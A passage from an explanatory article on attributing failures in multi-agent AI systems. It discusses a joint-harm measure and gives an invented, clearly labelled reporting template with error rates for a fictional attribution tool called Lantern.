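HANSARD also includes a measure for harm that several agents cause together. If v(A) is the reduction in the chance of harm when the whole set of agents A is removed, and v(a) the reduction when only agent a is removed, then

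ρ = (v(A) − Σ v(a)) / v(A)

Suppose two agents each supply the wrong refund limit, and either one is enough to cause the overpayment. Removing one agent changes nothing, but removing both prevents the overpayment, so ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If both agents are needed to cause the overpayment, removing either prevents it, so ρ = (1 − 2)/1 = −1. An engineer can therefore use ρ to tell whether one repair is enough. Shapley shares would not show this because they are equal in both cases.

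None of this has experimental support yet. Sardianos and colleagues describe their proposal as "an architecture, not a system", and they report no implementation, error rates or costs. They have not calibrated ρ, and they consider the largest gap to be the question of when a re-run is valid. They recommend withholding grade E2 if a provider changes a hosted model without notice. The grades are still useful as wording for a report, because they separate a description of the trace from a claim about the cause.

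### A reporting template

The report below is for Lantern, a fictional attribution tool. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Lantern 2.1, with its rules, prompts and model fixed before the test |
| Definition of the cause | The earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, with the agent continuing by itself |
| Case sources | 120 planted failures from 24 templates; 40 natural failures from one company, with causes confirmed by re-running; 60 clean controls; 20 failures without the evidence needed to name a cause |
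| Links to the rules | An outside team chose the cases without seeing Lantern's rules. A model from the same developer as Lantern's drafted 12 of the natural labels. Without those 12, the confident-wrong rate on natural failures is 8 of 28 (29%). |
| Threshold | 80% confidence, fixed before the test |
| Repeated runs | Three per case. The counts below are from the first run. The average confident-wrong rate on natural failures over all three is 26%. |
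| Outside the tested range | Traces above 200,000 tokens, systems with more than four agents, attacks, falsified tool results, and logs without model inputs |
| Suitable use | Suggesting where to look in a run already known to have failed |

| Outcome | Planted | Natural | Clean | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right cause, confident | 78 | 12 | – | – |
| Right cause, below the threshold | 6 | 2 | – | – |
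| Wrong cause, confident | 9 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong cause, below the threshold | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Reported no fault | 6 | 4 | 54 (right) | 2 |
| Abstained | 15 | 8 | 3 | 13 (right) |
| Total | 120 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Confident-wrong rate over all cases (95% interval) | 7.5% (2–22%) | 25% (14–40%) | 3.3% (1–11%) | 20% (8–42%) |
| Confident-wrong rate over confident answers | 9 of 87 (10%) | 10 of 22 (45%) | – | – |

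| Family of planted fault | Cases (templates) | Right | Confidently wrong | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | 25 (5) | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Loops | 25 (5) | 22 | 0 | 3 |
| Malformed tool calls | 25 (5) | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Broken instructions | 20 (4) | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Outdated documents (no rule covers these) | 25 (5) | 6 | 5 | 14 |

The interval for the planted failures is wide because all nine confident mistakes come from three templates, which account for five, three and one of them. The clustered standard error is almost twice the ordinary one, so the 120 cases give about as much information as 32 independent ones. The Wilson interval for 32 cases is 2% to 22%, compared with 4% to 14% if all 120 cases are treated as independent.

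The zero for tool errors is also uncertain. The upper bound on the rate is 11% if the 25 cases are independent, and 45% if only the five templates are.

An engineer with a confident answer about a real failure should use the error rate of 10 in 22, not 9 in 87. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 27% to 65%, so the answer may be about as likely to be wrong as right. If the incident lies outside the tested range, no rate in the report applies, and investigators should note this in the incident report. Once they have confirmed the cause by re-running the agent, they can add the incident to the next test, as long as Lantern's developers have not used it to adjust the rules.
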